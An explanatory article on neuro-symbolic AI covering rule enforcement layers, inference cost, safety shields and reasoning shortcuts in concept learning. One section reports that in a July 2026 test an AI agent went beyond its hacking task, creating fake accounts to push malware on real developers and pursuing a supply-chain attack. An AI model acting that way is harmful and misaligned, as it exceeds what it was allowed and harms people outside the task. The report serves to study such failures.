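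Logic Tensor Networks also use a different logic, called fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on degrees of truth. In a common version, "A or B" has the value a + b − ab. For the car with 0.9 and 0.2, that gives 0.92, the same as the probability. But "red light or red light" gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, although it means the same as "red light", which has the value 0.9. Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can therefore change what the system learns from it. Semantic loss avoids this because it gives logically equivalent rules the same value. Logic Tensor Networks can also produce a forbidden output if the most likely combination of concepts already breaks the rules, such as a traffic light that is both red and green.

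Abductive learning applies the rules in reverse during training. Suppose the correct action is "stop" but the network has detected no hazard. The software finds the combination of concepts closest to the network's guess that would justify stopping, and trains the network as if that combination were correct. A red light alone and a pedestrian alone may be equally close, so the choice depends on how the engineers define closeness, and it may be wrong. After training, the system detects concepts and applies the rules to them in the usual direction, so Marconato and colleagues count it among the methods that rule out invalid outputs.

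### How often networks break rules

Ahmed's and Konathala's teams both measured the effect of enforcement on tasks where the parts of a valid answer have to fit together. In one, a network had to find the shortest route between two points on a grid of 16 points with some connections missing. In another, it saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four more. The hardest task used maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where the network had to mark the easiest path from one corner to the opposite one. An output broke the rules if, for example, the path had a gap or two kinds of sushi shared a rank.

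The table gives the percentage of outputs that broke the rules. For Ahmed and colleagues, "rules in training only" means training with a semantic loss. For Konathala and colleagues, it means training with their rule layer and then removing it.

| Task | Study | No rules | Rules in training only | Rules enforced at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route on a small grid | Ahmed and colleagues | 93.0% | 24.8% | 0% |
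| Sushi ranking | Ahmed and colleagues | 97.3% | 30.2% | 0% |
| Warcraft map, 12 × 12 | Ahmed and colleagues | 43.1% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Warcraft map, 12 × 12 | Konathala and colleagues | 37.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Warcraft map, 30 × 30 | Konathala and colleagues | 93.6% | 90.6% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the other columns are more informative. A penalty prevented most violations on the two small tasks but hardly any on the Warcraft maps. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, which cut violations to 8.4% on the routes task and 4.0% on the sushi task, which might be low enough for recommending sushi.

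The plain networks did so badly partly because one mistake is enough to ruin a path. On the 12 × 12 maps in the earlier study, the plain network classified 97.7% of individual squares correctly, which leaves about three wrong squares per map on average. A network that only has to choose between "stop" and "go" doesn't face this problem, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often a driving network would run a red light.

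Enforcing the rules also improved accuracy. When Konathala and colleagues added their layer to a network that had been trained without any rules, the share of 12 × 12 maps on which it found the minimum-weight path rose from about 60% to 78%. Training with the layer from the start added almost nothing further, so engineers could get nearly all the benefit by applying the rules at run time, without retraining the network.

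A valid answer may still be a poor one. On the 30 × 30 maps, every path the layer produced was valid, but only 12.1% were optimal. Ahmed and colleagues found a larger gap on eight datasets about gene functions. Under the rule they used, a system that assigns a gene to a category must also assign it to any broader category that contains it. Their layer never broke this rule and was right about nearly all of the individual categories, but on every dataset it got the complete set of categories right for less than 8% of the genes.

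Game maps and digit sums are very different from driving and medical care. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that researchers often design toy tasks to suit the method they are proposing, and exclude such tasks from their own comparisons of neuro-symbolic and black-box systems. Their objection is weaker against the finding of zero rule violations, which holds for any task on which the layer can run, than against the gains in accuracy, which might be much smaller on other tasks.

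### The cost of exact inference

The layer may require too much computation to run. The DeepProbLog formula adds up combinations of concepts, and each new yes-or-no concept doubles their number. Twenty concepts have about a million combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

Some rules have shortcuts. If a car must stop for any of twenty hazards, a program can multiply together the probabilities that each hazard is absent and subtract the result from 1, instead of going through a million combinations. DeepProbLog looks for such shortcuts automatically. Before it calculates anything, it translates the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that it can evaluate quickly. But some sets of rules have no small circuit, and Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially, until it becomes impossible to build or store.

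A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) explain in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that exact inference of this kind is among the hardest problems in the class #P. These problems involve counting the combinations that satisfy the rules or, here, adding up their probabilities, whereas problems in the more familiar class NP involve only deciding whether any such combination exists. Even approximating the answer with a guaranteed margin of error is NP-hard in general.

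The difficulty appears quickly in practice. In tests by Konathala and colleagues, DeepProbLog's method took 58 seconds for one pass through the training data for sums of two digits. With sixteen digits, it exceeded the five-second limit per example. Every earlier exact method also ran out of time on the 30 × 30 maps.

Researchers therefore approximate, and the effect on the guarantee depends on how they do it. One common approach keeps only the most probable ways of reaching a conclusion. In the earlier example, where the red light and the pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4, a program that keeps only one reason for stopping calculates the probability of "stop" as 0.4 instead of 0.64, and a car with a threshold of 0.5 drives on. Another approach trains a second network to estimate the sum. Its estimate for a forbidden output may be slightly above zero, in which case the guarantee is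 lost, because it depended on multiplying by exactly zero.

On the 30 × 30 maps, the approximate methods that finished produced valid paths about 6% of the time, no better than a network with no rules. They may do better on other problems. Konathala and colleagues found that one approximate method was more accurate than their own layer at adding pairs of 100-digit numbers (28.0% against 13.8%).

A more careful kind of approximation calculates limits that the true answer can't cross. With probabilities of 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian, the combination "red light only" has a probability of 0.72. A program that has counted only this combination can already conclude that "stop" has a probability of at least 0.72. That is above one half, so the decision is settled and the program can skip the remaining combinations. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that narrow such limits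 until they are tight enough or time runs out. If time runs out first, the system at least has a record that the decision is still open, and can fall back on a cautious action.

Approximation is also less dangerous during training than afterwards. A rough calculation in training may produce a worse network, but if an exact layer checks the finished system's outputs, they will still be valid. The network can be considerably worse, though. Maene and colleagues found that networks were hard to train with common approximations, even on problems small enough to solve exactly.

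Konathala and colleagues' layer is fast because it settles the parts of an output one at a time instead of adding up probabilities. At each step, it works out which values the rules still permit and takes the one the network scored highest. A preparatory step rewrites the rules so that no early choice can leave a later part without a permitted value. The layer could handle sums of 1,024 digits.

Such a layer doesn't calculate how likely it is that a stop is required. Choosing one part of the output at a time can also miss a better overall answer, since an early choice may force poor ones later. The preparatory step can take exponentially long if the rules connect many parts of the output. The layer makes enforcement practical for more problems, but some sets of rules remain hard to enforce.

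### Shields, and an agent that had none

A shield checks an action that another system proposes, rather than calculating the right action itself. In the car, a network might propose "go" while the list of detected concepts includes a red light. The shield would replace "go" with "stop" before any command reached the brakes or the accelerator. Marra and colleagues note that a shield can also work during training, when a system that learns by trial and error might otherwise try something dangerous.

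Engineers can often add a shield without changing the network, but the shield has to look ahead. A car approaching a red light at full speed breaks no rule until it crosses the line, and by then it is too late for the shield to act. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 14 metres to stop. On packed snow it might need nearly 50 metres. If the shield's model of the world contains only dry roads, the car will slide across the line on snow even though the shield's calculation is correct for a dry road. Looking ahead also takes time, because with five possible actions at each moment, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten actions.

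When engineers can't be sure about the road or what the car has detected, they may have to accept a weaker guarantee, such as that the probability of a violation won't exceed a stated limit.

An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when an agent, a model that takes actions by itself, has no such barrier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well they can hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, which developed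 the model. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's targets included the maintainer of a real software project.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on). In September, it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither result shows how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, but the July runs show that an agent can go beyond the task its testers intended when nothing stops it. Training may make agents keep to their task more often, but a shield would block any action it classed as forbidden.

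That would work only as well as the classification. Classification is easy for some rules. A program can enforce "no connections to outside computers" by reading the address on each request, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. But requests aren't labelled as harmful or harmless, so to enforce a rule against harmful actions, a shield would need a network to recognise them, and it would let through any that the network missed.

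## How a system can obey every rule and still misread its symbols

The detection failures described so far were accidents, such as low sun washing out a traffic light. Engineers may be able to reduce these with a better camera or more training images. But a network can also misread its symbols systematically and still fit its training data perfectly. The rule layer then applies the right rules to incorrect facts but still produces correct outputs, so checking only the outputs won't reveal the error.

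### Correct outputs from the wrong process

A pupil who thinks that × means "add" will get 2 × 2 right, and a teacher who sets only that question won't find the mistake. AI systems that answer questions can also reach the right answer by the wrong method. Marconato and colleagues imagine asking a model for the birthplace of the man who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*, with the hint that it was a city in the Orange Free State. The model is supposed to identify J. R. R. Tolkien and then find out where he was born, but it could answer "Bloemfontein" just because the question mentions the Orange Free State. In 2019 Jiang and Bansal found that models trained on certain question-answering datasets often matched keywords in this way.

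Explicit rules determine how a system gets from its concepts to its output, but not what the concepts mean. As Marra and colleagues point out, a correct answer therefore doesn't show by itself that the system reasoned as intended or interpreted its symbols as specified.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own, independent of the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A rule layer has much the same problem. The rule "if red light or pedestrian, stop" would work just as well if the programmer had used A and B in place of "red light" and "pedestrian".

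Harnad distinguished discrimination, giving different symbols to different kinds of things, from identification, giving each kind the right symbol. A program that labels every horse "cat" and every cat "horse" discriminates perfectly between the two animals but identifies neither.

Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether full grounding requires bodily experience or whether images or even text might be enough. For the self-driving car, it is enough to test whether the output named "red light" is active when there is a red light, and only then. Programmers can easily take this match for granted, because in an ordinary logic program a symbol means whatever its author uses it to mean. In a neuro-symbolic system, the meaning depends on what the network learned.

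### A car that reads pedestrians as red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) presents the first detailed theory of reasoning shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a case where a system fits the training outputs as well as possible, but its concepts don't match the true ones. If a network makes an ordinary mistake, such as sometimes missing a pedestrian so that the car drives on, the output is wrong and more training can reduce the error, but a shortcut leaves no output error to reduce.

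The main example is a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Its training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". If the concept extractor learns to report a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, and never reports a pedestrian, the car will still stop every time it should.

Suppose engineers reuse the same concept extractor in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light, but it must still stop for pedestrians.

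| On the road | Concepts detected | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | **Stop** |

The ordinary car is right in all four situations, while the ambulance drives at the pedestrian in both situations that include one. Yet the ambulance has obeyed its rules, because they allow it to cross a red light and it detected only a red light. Its output is valid in the sense used here.

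The X-ray network relied on the word "portable" because of a coincidence in its training images. The car's shortcut can arise without such a coincidence, because the faulty extractor fits the training set as well as the correct one does, even if the set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians, all correctly labelled.

Shortcuts can also arise when the training data are too sparse. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The same network reads each digit separately. It could learn to read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The system would then calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, getting both answers right.

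If someone then shows this system a 4 and a 3, it will calculate 3 + 1 and answer 4 instead of 7. The addition is correct and the rule hasn't changed, but a new pairing of digits from its training is enough to expose the error.

With even less information in the training labels, the concepts can become meaningless. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits, in which the system is told only that the first two digits must add up to the third, not what the sum is. A network can satisfy this rule on every example by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

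### Why more training doesn't help

The problem can be stated with three symbols. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, c the combination that the extractor detects, and β the function that the rules compute. The correct output is β(g) and the system's output is β(c). Training pushes the system towards

β(c) = β(g),

whereas correct grounding requires

c = g.

These two conditions are equivalent only if the rules give a different output for every combination. In the car example, three combinations lead to "stop": a red light, a pedestrian, or both. An image labelled "stop" could therefore show any of the three.

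Statisticians call something identifiable if enough data would single it out. Marconato and colleagues prove that a concept extractor is not identifiable from output labels if the rules give the same output for different combinations of concepts that are compatible with the training labels. The proof constructs a second extractor that fits equally well by altering the correct one so that, for two combinations with the same output, it reports one whenever the other is present. Every output stays the same, so the training error does too. Even an infinite supply of labelled images wouldn't rule out the altered extractor, provided that the network is flexible enough to learn it.

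The earlier example shows why training doesn't correct the misreading. With a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" was 0.92. If the network swaps the two numbers, the result is still 0.92. The training software calculates the same error in both cases, so that error can't steer the network towards the correct reading.

Switching to another kind of rule layer doesn't remove the problem either. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning can give different outputs when the network's concept predictions are uncertain, but they all give the same output when those predictions are certain. If a network predicts the wrong concepts with certainty and these lead to the right outputs, it will fit the training data with any of the three.

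### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues also proved a theorem in 2023 that makes it possible to count the shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network. Call a rule for turning true combinations into detected ones a reading, and write it as α. For example, the faulty car's reading turns "pedestrian only" into "red light only". The number of readings that fit the training data is

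Σ_α Π_g [β(α(g)) = β(g)]

The bracket equals 1 if the reading leads to the right output and 0 otherwise. The product covers every true combination that occurs in the training data, so a single wrong output removes a reading from the total. The sum covers every reading the network can learn. The correct reading always fits, so the number of shortcuts is the total minus one. The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that those concepts determine the output.

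The number of possible readings is easy to calculate when the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any reading. If M combinations lead to the same output, the network can read each of them as any of the M without changing the output, which makes M^M possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the outputs. For the car, three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

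A standard test case is XOR, a logical operation that outputs 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. There are four possible pairs of bits, and a network could read each pair as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations of readings. To fit the data, it must read 00 and 11 as pairs of equal bits, and 01 and 10 as pairs of different bits. Each pair then has two acceptable readings, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations fit all the data, and 15 of them are wrong.

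One of the 15 reads both 00 and 11 as 00, and both 01 and 10 as 01. It reports the first bit as 0 on every input, yet the system's output is always correct.

Now suppose that the same network has to read each bit separately, without seeing the other. It can read a single bit in only four ways: correctly, the wrong way round, always as 0, or always as 1. A network that always gives the same reading makes every pair look equal, so it gets 01 and 10 wrong. Reading the bits the wrong way round still works, because reversing both bits doesn't change whether they differ. The number of wrong readings that still give the right answers therefore falls from 15 to one, although the rule and the data are the same.

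The number of readings that fit the data grows very quickly in larger tasks. With three bits, where the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, four combinations lead to each output. If the network reads all three bits together, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit the data. In a driving task with dozens of concepts, a thousand combinations might easily require the same action, and that action alone would multiply the total by 1,000^1,000, a number with 3,001 digits.

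These totals don't measure how likely a shortcut is. They include many readings that a network might never learn, and they give a harmless confusion the same weight as a deadly one. Mistaking a red light for a stop sign usually matters less than mistaking it for a pedestrian. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes among the wrong readings that a set of rules permits, those that a given network can learn, and those that training selects.

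Marconato and colleagues use the formula to identify four things that affect the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the design of the network and the error that training minimises. The digit example shows how much the data can matter. Counting order, two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so the original two examples allow 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the engineers add an example in which two 5s make 10, the network has to read 5 as 5 and therefore 4 as 4, which leaves six readings. If they also add an example in which 5 and 3 make 8, it has to read 3 as 3 and therefore 2 as 2, which leaves only the correct reading.

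So far the rules have been fixed and correct. Some systems learn their rules from data along with their concepts, so two errors can cancel out. A car might read red lights as green and also learn to stop at green lights. Marconato and colleagues report that these combined shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind.

### How wrong the concepts can be

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, study the same problem by measuring the size of the error instead of counting readings. To gauge how much the rules reveal about the concepts, they first count the concept combinations that the correct output rules out for each training example, and they call the average D. If there are C possible combinations, D is at most C − 1, which happens when every output leaves only one combination open.

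The car has four combinations. The label "go" rules out three of them, but "stop" rules out only one. If each label applies to half the images, D is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is below the maximum of 3.

Yang and colleagues prove that whenever D is below C − 1 and the network can learn any reading, there is a network with zero output error and unbounded concept error. The unbounded error is the training loss, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true combination. It is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The theorem therefore describes a network that assigns all its probability to wrong concepts.

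Such a network can still be right about some images. The car must read an empty road correctly, because no other combination leads to "go", so all of its mistakes are on images labelled "stop". The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training will produce such a network.

If the network can't learn every reading, the gap between concept loss and output loss has a limit. Yang and colleagues show that the expected gap is at most

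½ ln(C − D) + a constant,

where the constant depends on how the network is restricted. For the car, the first term is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. It falls to zero when every output leaves only one combination open.

They derive this limit under two different restrictions, and neither gives engineers as much as they might hope. The first limits the network's confidence by capping how much more probable it can rate one combination than another. This keeps the loss finite, but the combination rated most probable may still be wrong. The second assumes that, after earlier training, the network never gives any wrong combination a probability above some small number ε. With ε = 0.1, the car's network would give the true combination a probability of at least 0.7 on every image, so this restriction already assumes most of what the engineers wanted to establish.

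### When correct outputs do imply correct concepts

The same theory also identifies tasks in which shortcuts are impossible. Suppose that the rule for two yes-or-no concepts is

output = 2 × first concept + second concept,

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The four combinations give the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who knows the output can work out both concepts, so a network that gets every output right must also get every concept right. If the rule were "first or second", three of the combinations would give the same output, as in the car.

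A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey, generalises this. If there are no shortcuts, any system that fits the training outputs perfectly has the correct concepts for the combinations it was trained on. This holds even when the rules alone are ambiguous, as long as the data or the network's design excludes the other readings. The digit system with all four training examples is such a case.

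The theorem needs one further condition, because its formula counts only definite readings and a network can hedge between them. For example, it might be certain that an image contains exactly one hazard while giving "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each. It would still output "stop" with certainty, which is correct. The condition is that the rule layer must not become more certain of its output when the network hedges between combinations that lead to different outputs. DeepProbLog meets this condition. In systems that do, every hedged shortcut is a mixture of definite readings that fit the data, so a total of zero rules out hedged shortcuts as well.

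*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each task as a puzzle whose solutions are the readings that fit. The task is learnable if the puzzle has a unique solution; if it has several, the expected error depends on how much they differ. A system may therefore still learn some concepts reliably from a task with shortcuts. After the digit system has learned that two 5s make 10, its six remaining readings agree on 4 and 5 and differ only on 2 and 3.

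The car can improve in the same way if each training image comes with two labels, one for the ordinary car and one for an ambulance in an emergency. A red light alone would be labeled "stop, go", and any image with a pedestrian would be labeled "stop, stop". Only a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light would still share the same labels. The number of readings that fit would fall from 27 to 2² = 4. Under all four, the car would detect every pedestrian and could be wrong only about whether there was also a red light.

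*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a simple test that can reveal some ambiguous tasks. The test checks whether two concept values can be swapped in one fitting reading to produce another. If such a pair exists, the task has a shortcut. If none exists, the task may still have one, because two readings can differ by more than a single swap. The paper therefore also provides a procedure that checks whether the rules leave only one reading.

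The guarantees so far assume a perfect fit, which real systems seldom achieve. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows for some output errors. It applies when an input consists of k separate items, such as k digits, and the same network reads each of them. When all the items have the same value, the rule must also give a different output for each possible value. Addition meets this requirement, because two 4s make 8 and two 5s make 10. Two-bit XOR doesn't, because 00 and 11 both give 0, which is why one wrong reading survived. Three-bit XOR does, because 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1. A network that reversed all three bits would get every output wrong, so reading the bits separately removes every shortcut.

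When the requirement is met, the concept error is at most roughly

(output error)^(1/k),

multiplied by a constant. To see where the exponent comes from, suppose that a network reads 5 as 6 in 10% of images. If its errors on different images are independent, it will misread both digits in 1% of the pairs of 5s, and the system will answer 12 instead of 10. A 10% concept error therefore produces at least a 1% output error on those pairs. Conversely, an output error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, ignoring the constant.

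This guarantee weakens as the number of items grows. With ten items, an output error of 1% would allow a concept error of 0.01^(1/10), or about 63%. The theorem also requires much more training data as items are added. To halve the permitted concept error, engineers would need roughly four times as many examples with two items, but about a thousand times as many with ten.

The argument also depends on training data in which equal items occur together. The digit system that learned from only two examples used addition and read each digit separately, but neither example contained two 5s or two 3s. The training data therefore did not rule out 59 wrong readings, even though the rule was of the right kind.

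The result is harder to apply to the car, because a red light and a pedestrian are different types of object and appear in the same image. To read them separately, the system would first have to find and cut out the relevant parts of the scene. Another network or people would have to mark those parts, which can introduce new errors.

### What a shortcut leaves intact and what it damages

Defenders of neuro-symbolic systems can reply that misread symbols don't matter if the outputs are right. Marconato and colleagues, who have done much of the work on shortcuts, largely accept this for applications that need only accurate and valid outputs. The ordinary car still stops for a pedestrian its program has labelled a red light, so the wrong label does him no harm. The rule layer also still blocks forbidden outputs, whatever its symbols mean.

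The survey describes a similar case in which an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The order doesn't matter, so the agent can confuse the names of the two objects without performing worse. Some confusions are also harmless in driving. If a car must stop for any obstacle, it may not need to distinguish a fallen branch from a cardboard box.

A shortcut is also not a fair reason to prefer a purely neural system. An ordinary driving network has no "pedestrian" concept whose meaning anyone could check, and no guarantee of validity either. Someone who trusts the neural network because of its tested record should trust a neuro-symbolic system with an equally good record just as much, if both will keep doing the same task in the same conditions.

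But this defence gives up much of the original case for rules. Supporters of rule-following systems promised not only a good record on familiar data, but also that engineers could change the rules without retraining the network. Shortcuts can make such changes dangerous. Suppose a car with the pedestrian shortcut has driven safely in Britain, and its owners take it to an American state that allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping. An engineer adds the new rule. When a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, it wrongly detects a red light, stops and then turns right, possibly into the pedestrian.

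A shortcut can also make a system too cautious. Yang and colleagues describe a car that confuses red lights with vehicles ahead. It learned to stop for either, but a new task requires it to stop only for vehicles. It may therefore stop at a red light when it should keep moving, which could be dangerous. Further training can spread the confusion to new concepts. If engineers teach the car with the pedestrian shortcut to stop at stop signs, its network may learn to classify stop signs as red lights too.

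Misread symbols also lead to wrong explanations. The car that stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights will report a red light as the reason.

The damage to formal verification may be harder to notice. Verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a given range, instead of testing it on examples. An engineer might want to prove that a new driving network always stops the car when a pedestrian is on the road. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so the engineer takes the definition from an existing concept extractor, perhaps another company's. The verification software then searches for an input on which the extractor reports a pedestrian and the driving network doesn't stop the car.

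If that extractor has the car's shortcut and never reports a pedestrian, no such input exists. The software will then correctly prove the property as written for any driving network, including one that never brakes.

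## How often symbols are misread in experiments, and what prevents it

The theory describes misreadings a network could learn, but ordinary training might rarely produce them. To find out how often it does, researchers train systems only on output labels and compare the concepts the systems detect with the true ones. They often report an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

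### High label scores beside low concept scores

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues began with training sets that contained every possible combination of concepts. One task was three-bit XOR, in which the network received the bits themselves instead of images, so it only needed to copy its input. The other was adding two handwritten digits. For each of three methods (DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks), the team trained networks until 30 of them fitted the outputs almost perfectly. All of the XOR networks had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the digit networks, depending on the method.

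The training set for a second digit task, MNIST-EvenOdd, had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every training sum right. For example, it can read 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, since both make 12. The team also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, the full dashcam dataset behind the car example, where a system uses 21 concepts to predict which of four actions are safe.

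| Task | Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Guessing digits at random would score about 10, so the digit networks had learned to be consistently wrong. The driving result is harder to interpret because a concept extractor trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3, so difficult images and poor annotations explain much of the shortfall. Training on actions alone accounts for roughly the other 21 points.

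*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap on MNIST-Half, which uses selected pairs of the digits 0 to 4. The systems got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. On pairs missing from the training set, they still read about 40% of the digits correctly but got almost none of the sums right.

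*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a shared set of tests for this problem. It includes digit puzzles, logic puzzles about coloured shapes, and driving scenes. Most of the tasks come with a generator that can produce unfamiliar test cases, where shortcuts do the most damage. In one new task, a network reads the digits in a system of equations and has to give the results. The suite also tests purely neural models by extracting concepts from their internal activity. The paper calls getting good concepts "a far-from-solved problem" for both neuro-symbolic and purely neural systems.

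These benchmarks can't show how common shortcuts are in deployed products. Researchers built several of the tasks to provoke shortcuts, and a digit puzzle with 84 missing pairs doesn't represent commercial products. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the real-world frequency is hard to estimate. Nobody has published a good estimate, and the owner of a deployed system would need labelled concepts to produce one.

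### Looking for a shortcut

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. The number of possible readings grows too fast to list them all, so rsbench includes a program called countrss that translates the counting problem into logic. It represents each reading as a grid of yes-or-no entries showing which true concept becomes which detected one. It then writes a formula satisfied only by readings that fit the training data, and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The estimate has a stated probability of falling within a stated margin of error. The method assumes that the network processes each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

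A count of zero is reassuring, but a high count doesn't show which reading a network will learn. Engineers can check this after training by labelling the concepts in some test images and tabulating which true concepts the network reports as which. One summary of such a table is concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − (combinations the network reports ÷ combinations that exist)

The car that reports pedestrians as red lights uses only two of its four combinations, "nothing" and "red light", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. But a car that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" uses all four combinations and has a collapse of zero, even though it is wrong about every lone pedestrian. Engineers therefore need the whole table as well as the collapse score.

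Researchers without concept labels can train several networks and check whether they agree. If the task allows many shortcuts, different networks will probably learn different ones, so disagreement is a warning that symbols may be misread. Agreement proves little, because all the networks may have learned the same misreading.

Renaming the concepts afterwards works only if the network has shuffled their names, for example by labelling every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4. If it labels both 4s and 8s as 6s, renaming can't separate them again, because the information that distinguished them is gone.

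### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and penalize the network when it gets one wrong. On BDD-OIA, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its label score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The remedy didn't help with left turns, because annotators had marked the concepts that justify a left turn as absent in many images, and the network learned to do the same.

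A few labels may help very little. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the 2023 team labelled only the 4s and 9s. A person could work out other digits from these, because if one digit is a 4 and the sum is 12, the other must be an 8. Training did not reliably make use of this. The concept score rose to 21.5 with semantic loss but stayed below 1 with DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The team then added a second penalty, which pushed the network to use all ten digits about equally often. Together, the two penalties raised the concept score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks.

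In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, preventing every misreading requires engineers to label examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations (2²¹), though many would never occur on a road.

Pretrained vision-language models could supply the labels cheaply or act as the concept extractor themselves. There is good reason to expect this to help, since a model trained to match millions of images to their captions has probably had to learn the difference between a person and a traffic light. But the survey cites 2025 tests by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. It also cites Stein and colleagues, who prompted language models to generate both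 concepts and a program that used them. The models sometimes produced poorly grounded symbols that still led to accurate answers, much like a reasoning shortcut.

Models have improved greatly since those tests, so the failures are a poor guide to current error rates. But even an excellent general model may define a concept differently from a traffic law. For example, the two may differ on whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. An engineer would still have to compare the model's labels with a sample labeled by people who know the rule.

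### Extra information hidden in the concepts

A system can predict concepts correctly and still use information that their names don't describe. Researchers found this problem in concept bottleneck models, in which a network trained on concept labels predicts concepts and passes them to a final layer. That layer is usually a weighted sum with learned weights, not a set of rules. These models are appealing because a user can see which concepts led to an output, correct a mistaken one and watch the output change.

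Suppose such a model assigns a red light a probability of 0.97 on dry roads and 0.92 on wet roads. Both count as correctly identifying the red light, but the final layer could learn to treat 0.92 as a sign of rain and make the car brake earlier. A person reading the explanation would see only "red light", not that the weather had affected the decision. This problem, known as leakage, can occur even when concept accuracy is 100%, so the usual check against labelled examples won't detect it.

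Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 and found that the natural countermeasures did not fully remove it. One remedy is to round each probability to yes or no before it reaches the final layer, but accuracy may fall if the list of concepts omits something the task requires, such as the weather. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a design that passes on only yes-or-no concepts, takes account of how concepts depend on one another, and gives any missing information a separate channel. Their models predicted about as accurately as leaky ones and had much more accurate concepts. The separate channel is still opaque, but users can tell that it exists.

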